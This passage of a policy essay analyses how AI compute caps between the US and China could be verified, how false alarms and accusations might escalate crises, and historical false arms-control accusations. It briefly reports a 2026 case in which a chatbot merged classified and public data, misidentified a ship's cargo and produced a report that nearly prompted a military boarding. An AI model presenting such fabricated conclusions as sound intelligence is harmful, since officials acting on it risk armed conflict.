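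"More aggressive" need not mean a military attack. The measures that players often supported included investment, looser energy regulation and access to government data for AI companies. Predd and his co-authors do not say how many players, if any, recommended an attack.

The aggressive options would have required the government to bypass its usual decision-making, which is the detail most relevant to response time. Some players thought normal procedures were too slow even though the scenario gave China a year, four times as long as the three-month breakout in the earlier examples. Players also wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a durable advantage. In a real crisis, officials would have to do that analysis alongside everything else, which is a good reason to do it beforehand.

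The exercises can show which arguments persuade people with relevant experience and what information they find they lack, but not how likely an attack is. There were only six sessions, and the players came from one side. China's decisions were scripted, so the sessions could not produce a spiral in which each side reacts to the other's preparations. Players may be bolder than real officials because they would not have to answer for a war, though officials in a real crisis would also be more frightened and more tired.

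It is also unclear whether a belief in first-mover advantage makes people aggressive or whether people who already favor a hard line toward China find that belief attractive. RAND could test this by telling half of a set of otherwise identical groups that China needed three months and the other half that it needed two years. Any difference in their recommendations would be some evidence of the effect of breakout time. RAND could also put both countries under a compute cap, since breaking an agreement might alarm players more than a large research budget does.

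RAND's sessions and Abecassis's exercises for MIRI suggest that players readily choose covert and economic measures, which fall well short of bombing a nuclear power.

### When the target can retaliate with nuclear weapons

The closest historical case is the Soviet Union's quarrel with China in 1969. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in a border river that March. China had tested its first bomb less than five years earlier and had only a small arsenal. Fuhrmann writes that Moscow seriously contemplated striking China's nuclear facilities. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to such a strike. By October China's leaders feared an attack enough to leave Beijing and put their forces on alert.

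The Soviet Union did not attack, and border talks opened the same month. Even China's small and vulnerable arsenal may have been enough to deter it, though American disapproval and the prospect of a long war with a huge country probably helped. But the Soviet threats also led to an alert that a frightened enemy could have misread.

Nuclear weapons have not always deterred attacks on their owners' facilities. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, when Israel was widely believed to have a nuclear arsenal. The missiles missed by a long way, and Israel did not retaliate. Iraq was already at war and losing badly, so it had less to fear from escalation than the United States or China would have at the start of a crisis. Still, the case supports Mueller's view of limited attacks.

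None of Reiter's three wars began between two nuclear-armed states, and nobody has since started a preemptive war against a nuclear power. This record is more reassuring the more often states were tempted to strike first. If there have been twenty serious crises between nuclear powers, and each had a 14 percent chance of leading to a preemptive attack, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that all twenty ended without one. The record therefore makes a risk much above 14 percent per crisis hard to believe, but it doesn't rule out a risk of 5 or 10 percent. At 10 percent, five crises would bring a 41 percent chance of at least one attack.

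The record gives good reason to doubt that the United States or China would openly bomb the other's data centers on suspicion alone. Nuclear powers have considered similar attacks on each other but have not carried them out, and they have often held off even against weaker states with short breakout times. Covert sabotage is more plausible because it would spare the attacker much of the risk that has restrained governments so far. These cases are weak evidence about whether a government would break out first, which requires no attack. A government that resumed training on its own soil would avoid nearly all the consequences that deterred Kennedy, Johnson and Meir from striking first.

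## How ambiguous activity comes to be read as a violation

A state that resumed training on its own soil would not fire missiles or move troops, so its rival would have to infer the breakout from indirect signs. Nearly all of these signs also appear at data centers that comply with the cap.

### What inspectors and spies might see

In the crisis at sea, B sees power use jump at one of A's data centers and a camera feed fail for six hours. The table lists signs that inspectors or intelligence services might notice, with an innocent explanation for each.

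| Sign | Why it could mean a breakout | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Power use jumps overnight | Training keeps thousands of chips busy at once | Customers are using AI models more heavily |
| Trucks carry chips between sites | A is gathering chips for a large run | The operator is replacing failed chips |
| A halts an inspection | A is hiding what the chips are doing | The inspectors came too close to a military system |
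| Network traffic between data centers rises | Several sites are training one model together | The operator is making backups or fighting off hackers |
| Engineers return from other jobs | A is assembling a training team | The operator needs them for repairs or security |

A crisis makes several of the innocent explanations more likely. Military analysts and worried citizens ask AI models more questions, hackers attack more often, and companies call in extra staff.

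Evidence about people is just as hard to interpret. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogs 28 ways to check limits on AI research, including whistleblower programs, interviews, and financial intelligence on hiring and chip rentals. Companies that once built frontier AI could still serve their existing models, so they would keep employing people who know how to build the next one. Some research would leave almost no signs. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100 chips' worth of computing capacity. B therefore can't treat a lack of signs as proof that A is complying.

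Even an honest operator can fail an audit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a check in which inspectors estimate from power use how much computing a site has done, then subtract the work its operator has declared. To leave no room for hidden training, they would assume that the chips run very efficiently. If they assume 50 percent of the theoretical maximum and an honest operator manages only 40 percent, a fifth of the estimated computing will seem to be undeclared, although it never took place. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, that is the output of 20,000. The paper suggests that inspectors assume an efficiency operators can reach in practice, and help operators reach it.

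### Why permitted use and prohibited training look alike

Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), argue that two properties determine how much this hinders arms control. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a civilian use from a military one. Integration is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need to look closely when distinguishability is low, but a close look will expose other secrets if integration is high.

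One way to judge how easily permitted and prohibited uses can be distinguished is to ask four questions: whether they look physically different, whether they need different development work, whether states deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. AI uses under a compute cap are hard to tell apart on all four. The same chips, in the same building and with the same staff, can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a prohibited model in the afternoon. Battleships were much easier to monitor because no merchant ship had heavy armor and large guns.

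Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 weapon technologies and found that arms control agreements almost never emerged when a technology's military uses were hard to distinguish from its civilian ones and the technology was highly integrated into both the military and the civilian economy. Anti-satellite weapons fell into this "dead zone", as they call it, during the Cold War. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, because some systems built for other purposes could also destroy satellites, and that inspections might reveal too much about other American space systems.

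Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors who visit a nuclear plant learn little about a country's other forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors from the Soviet bloc would steal industrial secrets. They also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack.

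Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to fail. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they add that AI could cut the time needed to convert civilian systems to military use from months to hours. Their pessimism applies only partly to a compute cap, because they have in mind limits on military AI, which would require inspectors to know what a system is for. Under a cap, inspectors need to know whether a cluster is training a model and how large the run is, whoever will use the result.

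A data centre's power use can help show whether it is training an AI model or serving customers. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly. Customers' requests arrive irregularly and blur this pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that looks for the pattern. When operators did not try to hide their training runs, it found at least 96 percent of them from five minutes of simulated power data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Metering power also reveals far less confidential information than having an inspector read a company's code.

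But the detector looks for a rhythm that work other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues list innocent work that could set it off, such as testing a finished model on a large batch of questions or running servers that only process long prompts. The chips' own power controls can also produce a regular pulse. Some training is also legal under MIRI's draft, which allows small runs without permission and larger ones with approval. A permitted run has the same kind of rhythm as a prohibited one, so inspectors would also have to measure how much computing each run used to tell them apart.

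### How much an alarm proves

Suppose B thinks there is a 5 percent chance that A is cheating. B has a test that detects 90 percent of violations but also gives a false alarm in 10 percent of innocent cases. If the test goes off, the chance that A is cheating is only about 32 percent, though B may be tempted to conclude that A is almost certainly cheating.

To see why, imagine 1,000 situations like this one. A is cheating in 50 of them, and the test catches 45. A is innocent in the other 950, and the test goes off in 95. That makes 140 alarms, of which 45 are real:

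Chance of cheating after an alarm = 45 / (45 + 95) = 0.32

False alarms outnumber real ones because innocent activity is much more common than cheating. In the same calculation, cutting the false-alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent would raise the chance that an alarm is real to 83 percent.

Even a 1 percent false-alarm rate causes trouble when inspectors run many checks. If they check 200 sites every month, they make 2,400 checks a year and can expect 24 false alarms, even if nobody cheats. Over a twenty-year cap, there would be 480. The number of sites would probably grow, too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that better algorithms make smaller amounts of computing power more capable, so it is hard to exempt small data centers. With 2,000 sites, there would be 240 false alarms a year.

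Continuous monitoring raises the number of checks much further. A detector that judged each five-minute stretch of power data separately, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, would go off about three times a day at each innocent site. Kimpson, Baker and Graham instead combine a day's readings into one verdict, which gave three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of innocent operation, though real data centers may produce more.

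Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a different method on a real chip. Inspectors first record the current that a chip draws during permitted work, and a monitor then flags anything that looks different. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test was too short to give a reliable rate, but at that rate 100,000 chips would set off about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to judge many chips together.

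The monitor also depends on complete records. When Kimpson left idle time out of the records, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time. In calm times, inspectors would quickly recognize a constant alarm as a fault in the monitor. During a crisis, A might move customers off its chips for the first time, as in the earlier example, and B would see a whole data center go into alarm at once.

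The crisis also changes how B interprets each alarm. After the collision, B's estimate of the chance that A would break out rose from 5 percent to 20 percent. If B starts from 20 percent, an alarm that used to imply a 32 percent chance of cheating now implies 69 percent. But innocent anomalies are more common in a crisis. If the false-alarm rate has risen from 10 percent to 30 percent, the right figure is 43 percent. A government that adjusts for its rival's hostility but not for the higher false-alarm rate will overestimate the chance of cheating.

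B can make a similar mistake by counting the same evidence twice. It raised its estimate to 40 percent because it saw that chips were idle and engineers had been recalled, so another agency's report of idle chips should hardly change the estimate. Repeated alarms may also add little if they have the same cause. Two independent alarms would raise the chance of cheating from 5 percent to 81 percent, but a site that tests models every night will set off the detector each time.

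### When to accuse

B now has to decide whether to accuse A. If A is innocent, the accusation damages relations and perhaps the agreement. If A is guilty and B stays silent, the violation continues. On average, B does better by accusing when

chance of cheating > cost of a false accusation / (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed violation)

The threshold has the same form as the one in Schelling's game, with an accusation in place of an attack. Suppose a false accusation causes a loss of 40 and a missed violation causes a loss of 60. The threshold is then 40/(40 + 60), or 0.4. If an alarm implies a 32 percent chance of cheating, staying silent is better, because its expected loss is about 19, compared with about 27 for accusing.

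A short breakout time increases the loss from a missed violation. If a breakout takes a year and B lets one real alarm pass, B will probably get others while it can still respond. If the response margin is close to zero, B may not get another chance. If the loss from a missed violation rises to 160, the threshold for accusing falls to 40/200, or 0.2, and the same 32 percent probability is now enough for B to accuse. Silence has an expected loss of 51, while the expected loss from accusing is still 27.

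A behaves the same way in both cases, and B's evidence is no better in the second. B's response is reasonable given those stakes, but about two in three of the accusations it makes on this basis will be false.

Governments may think that a false accusation would do them serious harm. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members call for short-notice inspections at any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse. Scher notes that no state has ever used this right. But a chemical weapons program seldom threatens to make its owner dominant within months, so governments can wait more safely than they could with AI.

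### After the accusation

If A is innocent, its simplest defense is to let inspectors see everything. But A may refuse for a good reason, because the data center that B suspects may also handle military logistics or hold companies' trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe point out that an adversary can use what its inspectors learn to choose targets. With both militaries on alert, A might prefer not to show B's inspectors where the power lines enter the building, so it offers a visit to part of the site or a full visit in two weeks.

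This looks like guilt to B. Baker and colleagues write that verifiers could presume a violation from a refusal to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That rule makes sense in ordinary times, since otherwise a cheater could avoid detection by refusing access. But a refusal proves less when innocent states refuse more often. Suppose that 90 percent of cheaters would restrict access. If only 10 percent of innocent states would do the same in peacetime, a refusal raises the chance of cheating from 32 percent to 81 percent. If 60 percent of innocent states would do so in a crisis, a refusal raises it only to about 42 percent. These figures are invented, but B could easily apply the peacetime refusal rate in a crisis without noticing that it no longer holds.

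B may also be unable to show its evidence. If the first hint came from a spy or an intercepted call, publishing it could get the spy killed or end B's access to the calls. Baker et al. list the difficulty third parties have in verifying national intelligence as one of its weaknesses. B may therefore have to accuse A without offering proof. A cannot explain evidence it has not seen, and if A is innocent, it may conclude that B invented the charge to justify an attack or a breakout of its own.

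Allies would make the dispute harder to end. B can privately brief its closest partners, which depend on it for their security and have reason to believe its claims. A's partners hear only that B refuses to produce proof. Once governments have taken sides in public, an inspector who traces the activity to a broken cooling pump will be reporting to people who would be embarrassed to accept that explanation.

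Meanwhile A takes the accusation as a sign of a coming attack and prepares for it. It moves chips between sites, recalls engineers and halts inspections, all of which are in the table of suspicious signs. B sees these steps and grows more certain of a violation, although its own accusation caused them. Nobody has observed this sequence, because no cap exists. Either government could interrupt it by opening a site or sharing a source, but both are harder to do in a crisis.

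### The case for assuming the worst

B can apologize for a false accusation, but it may be unable to undo a rival's superintelligence, which would kill everyone if MIRI's researchers are right about the danger. The greater the harm from missing a violation, the lower B's threshold for accusing. An irreversible loss could push that threshold close to zero, in which case B should treat any unexplained sign as a breakout.

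MIRI's draft already applies this reasoning to hardware by requiring chips to stay off if inspectors cannot tell what they are doing. Scher and his co-authors also expect suspicion to be normal. They write that if states only had to hand over chips voluntarily, the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some.

Taken to its limit, however, the argument would lead B to accuse A regardless of the evidence. If B assigns a loss of 10,000 to a missed violation and 40 to a false accusation, the threshold for accusing A is a 0.4 percent chance of cheating. In the base-rate example, a clean test result still leaves a 0.6 percent chance that A is cheating. B would therefore accuse A after every inspection, and A would gain nothing by complying.

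The calculation also leaves out part of the harm from a false accusation. If A has done nothing wrong, it may decide that the cap offers it no protection and leave the agreement, after which both states would race to build the system that B was trying to prevent. This additional loss grows with the loss from a missed violation. In the right-hand column of the table, a false accusation still causes a loss of 40, but it also has a 25 percent chance of destroying the agreement, which is as bad as a missed violation.

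| Cost of a missed violation | Threshold if the agreement survives a false accusation | Threshold if a false accusation has a 25% chance of destroying it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40% | 48% |
| 160 | 20% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 22% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 20% |

With a 25 percent chance of collapse, the threshold never falls below 20 percent, however harmful a missed violation would be. When that harm is set at 160, the threshold is 33 percent, so the 32 percent alarm no longer justifies an accusation. Assuming the worst is therefore reasonable only if the agreement is likely to survive the mistake. Governments are most tempted to assume the worst in a crisis, when the agreement is least likely to survive a mistake, rather than in quiet times when they are talking to each other and it is most likely to survive.

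B can also act on a suspicion without treating it as proven. Baker and his co-authors list milder steps, starting with a request for clarification and a closer look at the suspicious site. For extreme cases, they suggest a precautionary pause, in which A switches off some or all of its AI chips while inspectors investigate. If a mistaken pause does 10 units of harm instead of 40, and a missed violation does 160, the original rule justifies a pause at a 6 percent chance of cheating. Unlike an accusation, a pause also stops any prohibited training on those chips.

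Pauses are still expensive. At $2 an hour per chip, a typical rental price for an H100, switching off 100,000 chips for a week costs about $34 million. Doing this for each of 24 false alarms a year would cost about $800 million, not counting the losses of customers who depend on the chips. In a crisis, A would also lose computing power that its armed forces might need while B's chips kept running, so A would probably refuse to pause unless B switched off a similar number.

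## False alarms and disputed violations on record

Governments have made B's choice before, over chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and missile defenses. They usually had much more time than a three-month breakout would allow, and they still misjudged several cases.

### Two accusations that inspectors disproved

In July 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of taking thiodiglycol, which is used to make mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, which is used to make nerve gas, to Iran. China angrily denied it. American planes and warships followed the ship around the Persian Gulf while diplomats looked for a country that would let it dock for a search, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. In late August the three governments involved were still working out a plan for Saudi officials to direct a search at the port of Dammam,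 the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993) reported. The inspectors searched the ship's 600 containers and found neither chemical. The State Department admitted this on 4 September, about six weeks after the accusation.

China demanded a formal apology and $13 million. The Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* reports that the State Department called the episode unfortunate but did not formally apologize. The money was trivial for either government, but the damage to American credibility may have mattered more. If Washington accused Beijing of a secret training run and refused to show its evidence, Chinese officials could point to the Yinhe, and their argument would be fair even if the new charge were true.

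The Yinhe was also an unusually easy case to settle. Inspectors only had to check whether the chemicals were in the containers, and the ship could not leave unnoticed. By contrast, an inspector who reached a suspected data center six weeks late would have to work out from logs and meter readings what the chips had been used for.

Five years later, the United States grew suspicious of a tunnel complex at Kumchang-ri in North Korea, which had agreed in 1994 to freeze its nuclear program. *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, a profile from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, traces the suspicion partly to satellite photographs that had shown tunnels and pipelines there in 1989, and to the military construction crew at the site, which had also built the country's main nuclear complex at Yongbyon. It adds that some analysts judged from the amount of excavated soil that the site could hold a reactor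 or a plant for extracting plutonium, and thought the dams and pipeline might be part of a cooling system. All of this fitted a hidden reactor well, but it also fitted an underground facility built for another purpose.

The suspicion became public in August 1998. Two weeks later, North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan. In talks that December, North Korean officials said the site was for storing food and asked for $300 million to let Americans see it. The two governments agreed on access the following March. North Korea got no cash, but after the visit it received 600,000 tons of food worth about $300 million. The Arms Control Association reported that the U.S. government insisted its food aid was strictly humanitarian.

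In May 1999, fourteen Americans spent three days at North Korea's Kumchang-ni site, measuring and filming every tunnel. Most of the tunnels were bare rock, and the team saw no sign that equipment had ever been installed, according to the US State Department's *Report on the US Visit to the Site at Kumchang-ni* (1999). This answered the worry that North Korea had cleared out the site in the nine months since August 1998. The tunnels were also the wrong size and layout for a plutonium reactor, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. A second visit in 2000 confirmed the result, though critics said North Korea could still convert the site.

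The visits cleared one site, but North Korea was cheating elsewhere, secretly acquiring equipment to enrich uranium around the same time with help from Pakistan. American analysts were right to distrust the North Korean government, although they were wrong about the tunnels. Inspectors under a compute cap could likewise be right to distrust a government but wrong about a particular site, and an embarrassing visit to a data center that was complying might make it politically harder to ask for the next visit.

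### How finding nothing became evidence against Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs. Iraq lied to inspectors for years and did not admit making biological weapons until 1995. It had also secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without keeping records good enough to prove it. Inspectors left in 1998, so by 2002 the American government was judging a country that had a long record of deception and had not been inspected for four years.

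In October 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. Part of the evidence for the nuclear program was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, but specialists at the Energy Department correctly thought they were for artillery rockets.

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and visited hundreds of sites. They found some missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no weapons stockpiles and no revived nuclear program. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that documents supposedly showing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic.

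These results did not reassure officials who already believed the weapons existed, since they could attribute the lack of finds to Iraq's skill at hiding things. But a search that would probably have found weapons, and found none, should make a government less sure that they exist. Donald Rumsfeld, the American defense secretary, liked to say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which is true when nobody has looked but mostly false after hundreds of visits. Iraq's unexplained records were some evidence that it still had weapons, but secretly destroying them would also have left paperwork missing.

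Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors in Iraq, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that the remaining work would take months. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. American-led teams then searched the country for about eighteen months and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. The war killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

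Robert Jervis, who later studied this failure, thought better analysis would have left the agencies much less certain but might not have reversed their conclusion, since Iraq behaved like a country with something to hide. How far the intelligence caused the war is also disputed. If President Bush had already decided to remove Saddam Hussein, a few more months of inspections might have changed nothing.

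### A suspicion that proved right

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defenses against nuclear missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could help guide interceptors toward incoming warheads.

In July 1983 an American satellite detected a ten-story radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It had been under construction for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, which described it as a possible "battle manager" for a nationwide missile defense. The site was almost 3,000 miles from the northeastern border. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but the Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* pointed out that it faced the wrong way for that and was ideally placed to fill the last gap in the Soviet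 early-warning network.

Washington immediately called the radar a violation but was slow to decide how to respond. Five years after the first sighting, a Pentagon-led study of "appropriate and proportionate responses" was still unfinished, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported. Moscow had let a group of Americans tour the site in 1987. In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart that the radar was for early warning and had been built there for convenience and to save money, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019). A month later he admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported. The Soviet Union later dismantled it.

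The Americans who saw the radar as a violation were right, but those who saw it as the start of a nationwide missile defense were probably wrong. Shevardnadze had an obvious interest in the milder explanation, that the Soviet Union had broken the rule to save money on construction, but it matches what outsiders had worked out from the radar's position. The difference matters because a country that could shoot down most incoming missiles would have threatened America's ability to retaliate.

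The treaty helped by basing its test on location and direction, which anyone with a good satellite photograph could check without knowing what Soviet planners intended. The training thresholds in MIRI's draft could, in principle, also be applied without knowing intent, but satellite photographs can't show how many operations a training run uses.

### The Chinese ship of spring 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military about another Chinese ship in the Middle East that was supposedly carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the episode that September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it.

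*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how the error spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Because the format was familiar, readers apparently took the report for ordinary analysis.

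Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. Officials looked closely at the intelligence only just before the planned operation, found that the claim came from a chatbot, and called the operation off. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

In the opinion of one anonymous CNN source, the report had "almost started a war." The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. China might have answered a boarding with protests and demands for compensation, as it did over the Yinhe. But inspectors boarded the Yinhe in 1993 under a negotiated plan, while in 2026 American troops were ready to board by force, during a war, before anyone had checked the claim's source.

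People were in charge at every stage, and Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the chatbot was under direct human supervision. The later understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should control major military decisions would not obviously have prevented the mistake, since humans were already making the decision, but on bad information. An agency monitoring a compute cap would face similar temptations. It would have far more power readings, shipping records and intercepts than its staff could read, and a short breakout time would give it a reason to skip the slow work of finding out how an AI system reached its answer.

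### The outages of November 2026

Several important American computer systems failed between 11 and 17 November 2026. The table lists the causes that the organizations or officials named, as reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) and *MAGA questions Trump administration after wave of tech outages* (Matthews, 2026).

| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
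|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft email and office services | A hidden defect in a network fix |
| 13 November | Air traffic communications; all flights grounded for over four hours | Data overload involving a new router |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase banking | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines systems | An internal failure |
| 17 November | Apple services | An internal update |
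| 17 November | A classified National Security Agency (NSA) network | Maintenance and security patching |

Many people believed the failures were an attack. Laura Loomer, a prominent Trump supporter, called them "very clearly a coordinated cyber attack" but offered no evidence. Senator Josh Hawley said that if it was all coincidence, it was the greatest in history. Tangermann (2026) reports in *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing* that shoppers began panic-buying. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or that hackers had caused them. The homeland security secretary put his confidence in that assessment at 98 percent.

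Hawley's remark leaves out a third possibility, that some failures had a shared, non-hostile cause. Cooper (2026), in *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says*, reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the outages came largely from a rush to patch systems against hackers armed with AI. The evidence for this is better for the NSA, where Clayton named the patch, than for the airlines and banks. But if many organizations hurry to fix the same flaws in the same month, their systems can fail together without an enemy or an extraordinary coincidence.

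Real attacks were happening too. On 16 November researchers found malicious code in website software used by 178 organizations, and a week later news emerged that hackers had broken into an unclassified CIA system. Nobody has connected either attack to the outages, but an official who said that week that hackers were active would have been correct, and could easily have blamed them for the outages as well.

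The United States was not in a standoff with China that week. In the crisis at sea, a rush to install one urgent patch could restart inspection cameras at a dozen of A's data centers on the same night. If B's classified network failed the next morning, B would be less able to check what had happened and would have a new reason to suspect A.

### How much time each case allowed

In the three-month breakout used earlier, B notices the first sign after two months and has about four weeks left. Only some of the real cases were short enough to fit into those four weeks.

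| Case | Time from suspicion to answer | Would four weeks have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Yinhe | About 6 weeks | No |
| Kumchang-ri | About 9 months | No |
| Iraq | About 2 years | No |
| Krasnoyarsk, whether it broke the treaty | Almost none | Yes |
| Krasnoyarsk, what it was for | About 6 years | No |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Not reported, but officials checked before boarding | Yes |
| November 2026 outages | Days, for most stated causes | Yes |

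A few weeks mattered most in correcting the Yinhe error. If Washington had needed an answer by 21 August, two weeks before it got one, the search would not have begun. At Kumchang-ri, losing the last four weeks would also have meant deciding before the team arrived. Iraq differs because the inspectors' results already supported the correct conclusion by March 2003, but the governments that went to war discounted them. For the 2026 ship, the margin was apparently so small that losing hours might have meant deciding too soon.

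These times partly reflect how urgent each government thought the matter was. Nobody expected the tunnels at Kumchang-ri to make North Korea dominant within months, so diplomats had time to negotiate over food aid. The searches were quick, taking about a week for the Yinhe and three days in the tunnels. Most of the delay came from negotiating access, and an inspection right agreed in advance could remove much of that delay.

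A government unwilling to wait could also have learned the truth by force. Marines boarding the Yinhe would have opened the same containers, and the invasion of Iraq did eventually show that the stockpiles were gone. Bombing a data center, however, could destroy the logs and chips that would have shown whether the training run ever existed.

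## Whether compute caps are more stable than open racing

A compute cap can cause disputes that open racing would not, because one government can accuse the other of breaking the cap or expel its inspectors. If A and B were racing openly, a jump in power use at one of A's data centers would be normal. Under a cap, B could treat the same jump as evidence of a violation. Anyone who favors a cap because it makes war less likely therefore has to show that it removes more danger than it adds.

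As of December 2026, the world is much closer to open racing than to a compute cap, and neither the United States nor China has openly attacked the other's data centers. This is only weak evidence that racing is stable, because even if racing carried a 3 percent chance of war each year, there would be an 89 percent chance of four years in a row without war.

| | Open racing | Cap with a long breakout time | Cap with a short breakout time |
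|---|---|---|---|
| How large a lead can grow | Very large, perhaps suddenly near the end | Hardly at all while both comply | Hardly at all until one side breaks out, then quickly |
| What each side sees | Published models, rough chip counts and whatever spies find | What inspectors find | What inspectors find, unless a crisis drives them out |
| Time to respond in a crisis | Years at first, perhaps weeks near the end | Many months | Weeks, in every crisis |
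| What an accusation means | A is getting too close, by B's own standard | A has broken a rule, and inspectors can check | A has broken a rule, and B may have to act before inspectors can check |

### How large a lead can grow

Under open racing, a small lead could grow quickly once one side automated AI research, and Delaney adds that the leader could use that lead to interfere with its rival's projects. A government that sees this coming has the clearest motive for preventive war, because the shift in power is large, fast and already under way. A working cap stops both sides well before either automates AI research. B still has to worry that A might break out, but a possible shift in power is a weaker reason for war than one B can see happening.

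A cap can hold two rivals close together for years, and a small violation matters more when they are close. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and its own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's speed. Both countries would still find the agreement worth its monitoring costs up to 18.9 months into a pause. With the same gap, that limit falls to 8 months if the follower's research runs at 27 percent of the leader's speed, and to 2.5 months at 42 percent. These figures depend on invented values for winning and losing, but the direction is believable, since a follower that can do its own research needs less time to catch a leader that has stopped.

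Near equals would also be nervous in a race, but a racing leader can hope to pull away, which would make the leader feel safer and the follower more desperate.

### Whether faster progress would bring clarity

Sarah Kreps, who studied attacks on nuclear programs with Fuhrmann, argues in the collection she wrote with colleagues that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. Governments then know that something powerful is coming, but not how far their rivals have got or what would provoke those rivals. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were unsure of each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten the uncertain period. She also thinks AGI could calm crises by forecasting, for example, how a rival would interpret a blockade. If both sides ran similar forecasts, they might misread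 each other less often.

On this view a cap is a mistake, because it would deliberately keep both countries in the uncertain period, perhaps for decades. But Kreps defends an open race, and she assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results, the size of computing facilities and disclosures about models. She admits that a state may end up worse off if it is open while its rival hides. Her remedies include tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use, which are also the main tools for verifying a compute cap.

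Her argument is therefore strongest against a cap with poor inspections. With good inspections, B would know more about A's training than it could expect to learn in a race. MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, would even let inspectors see the training data used in monitored runs, subject to restrictions. Competitors have little reason to show each other such data. But inspectors cannot see what A intends to do next year, and Kreps counts intentions among the things governments misread.

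The nuclear comparison also fits her conclusion poorly. The superpowers became calmer after 1962 because they installed a hotline, began to limit testing and built forces that could survive a first strike, not because weapons improved faster.

### The dangers of an unrestrained race

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that speed is itself dangerous. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and careful thinking about deterrence, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear forces might feel it had to strike on incomplete evidence. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated weapons on both sides react to each other faster than commanders can follow. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs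 drove stock prices down within minutes.

His evidence on safety comes from companies, which had already begun taking less care over it. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a published policy that allowed for relaxing its safeguards if competitors relaxed theirs. Companies that had sometimes delayed releasing a new model for many months were giving outside testers days or weeks to examine one. This doesn't show that states would do the same, but they would have at least as much reason to hurry.

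A compute cap would help with only some of these problems. It would reduce the pressure to release new models before anyone understood them and give diplomats more time. But a limit on training would not stop armed forces from putting existing models in charge of drones or air defenses, so a flash war could still happen under a cap.

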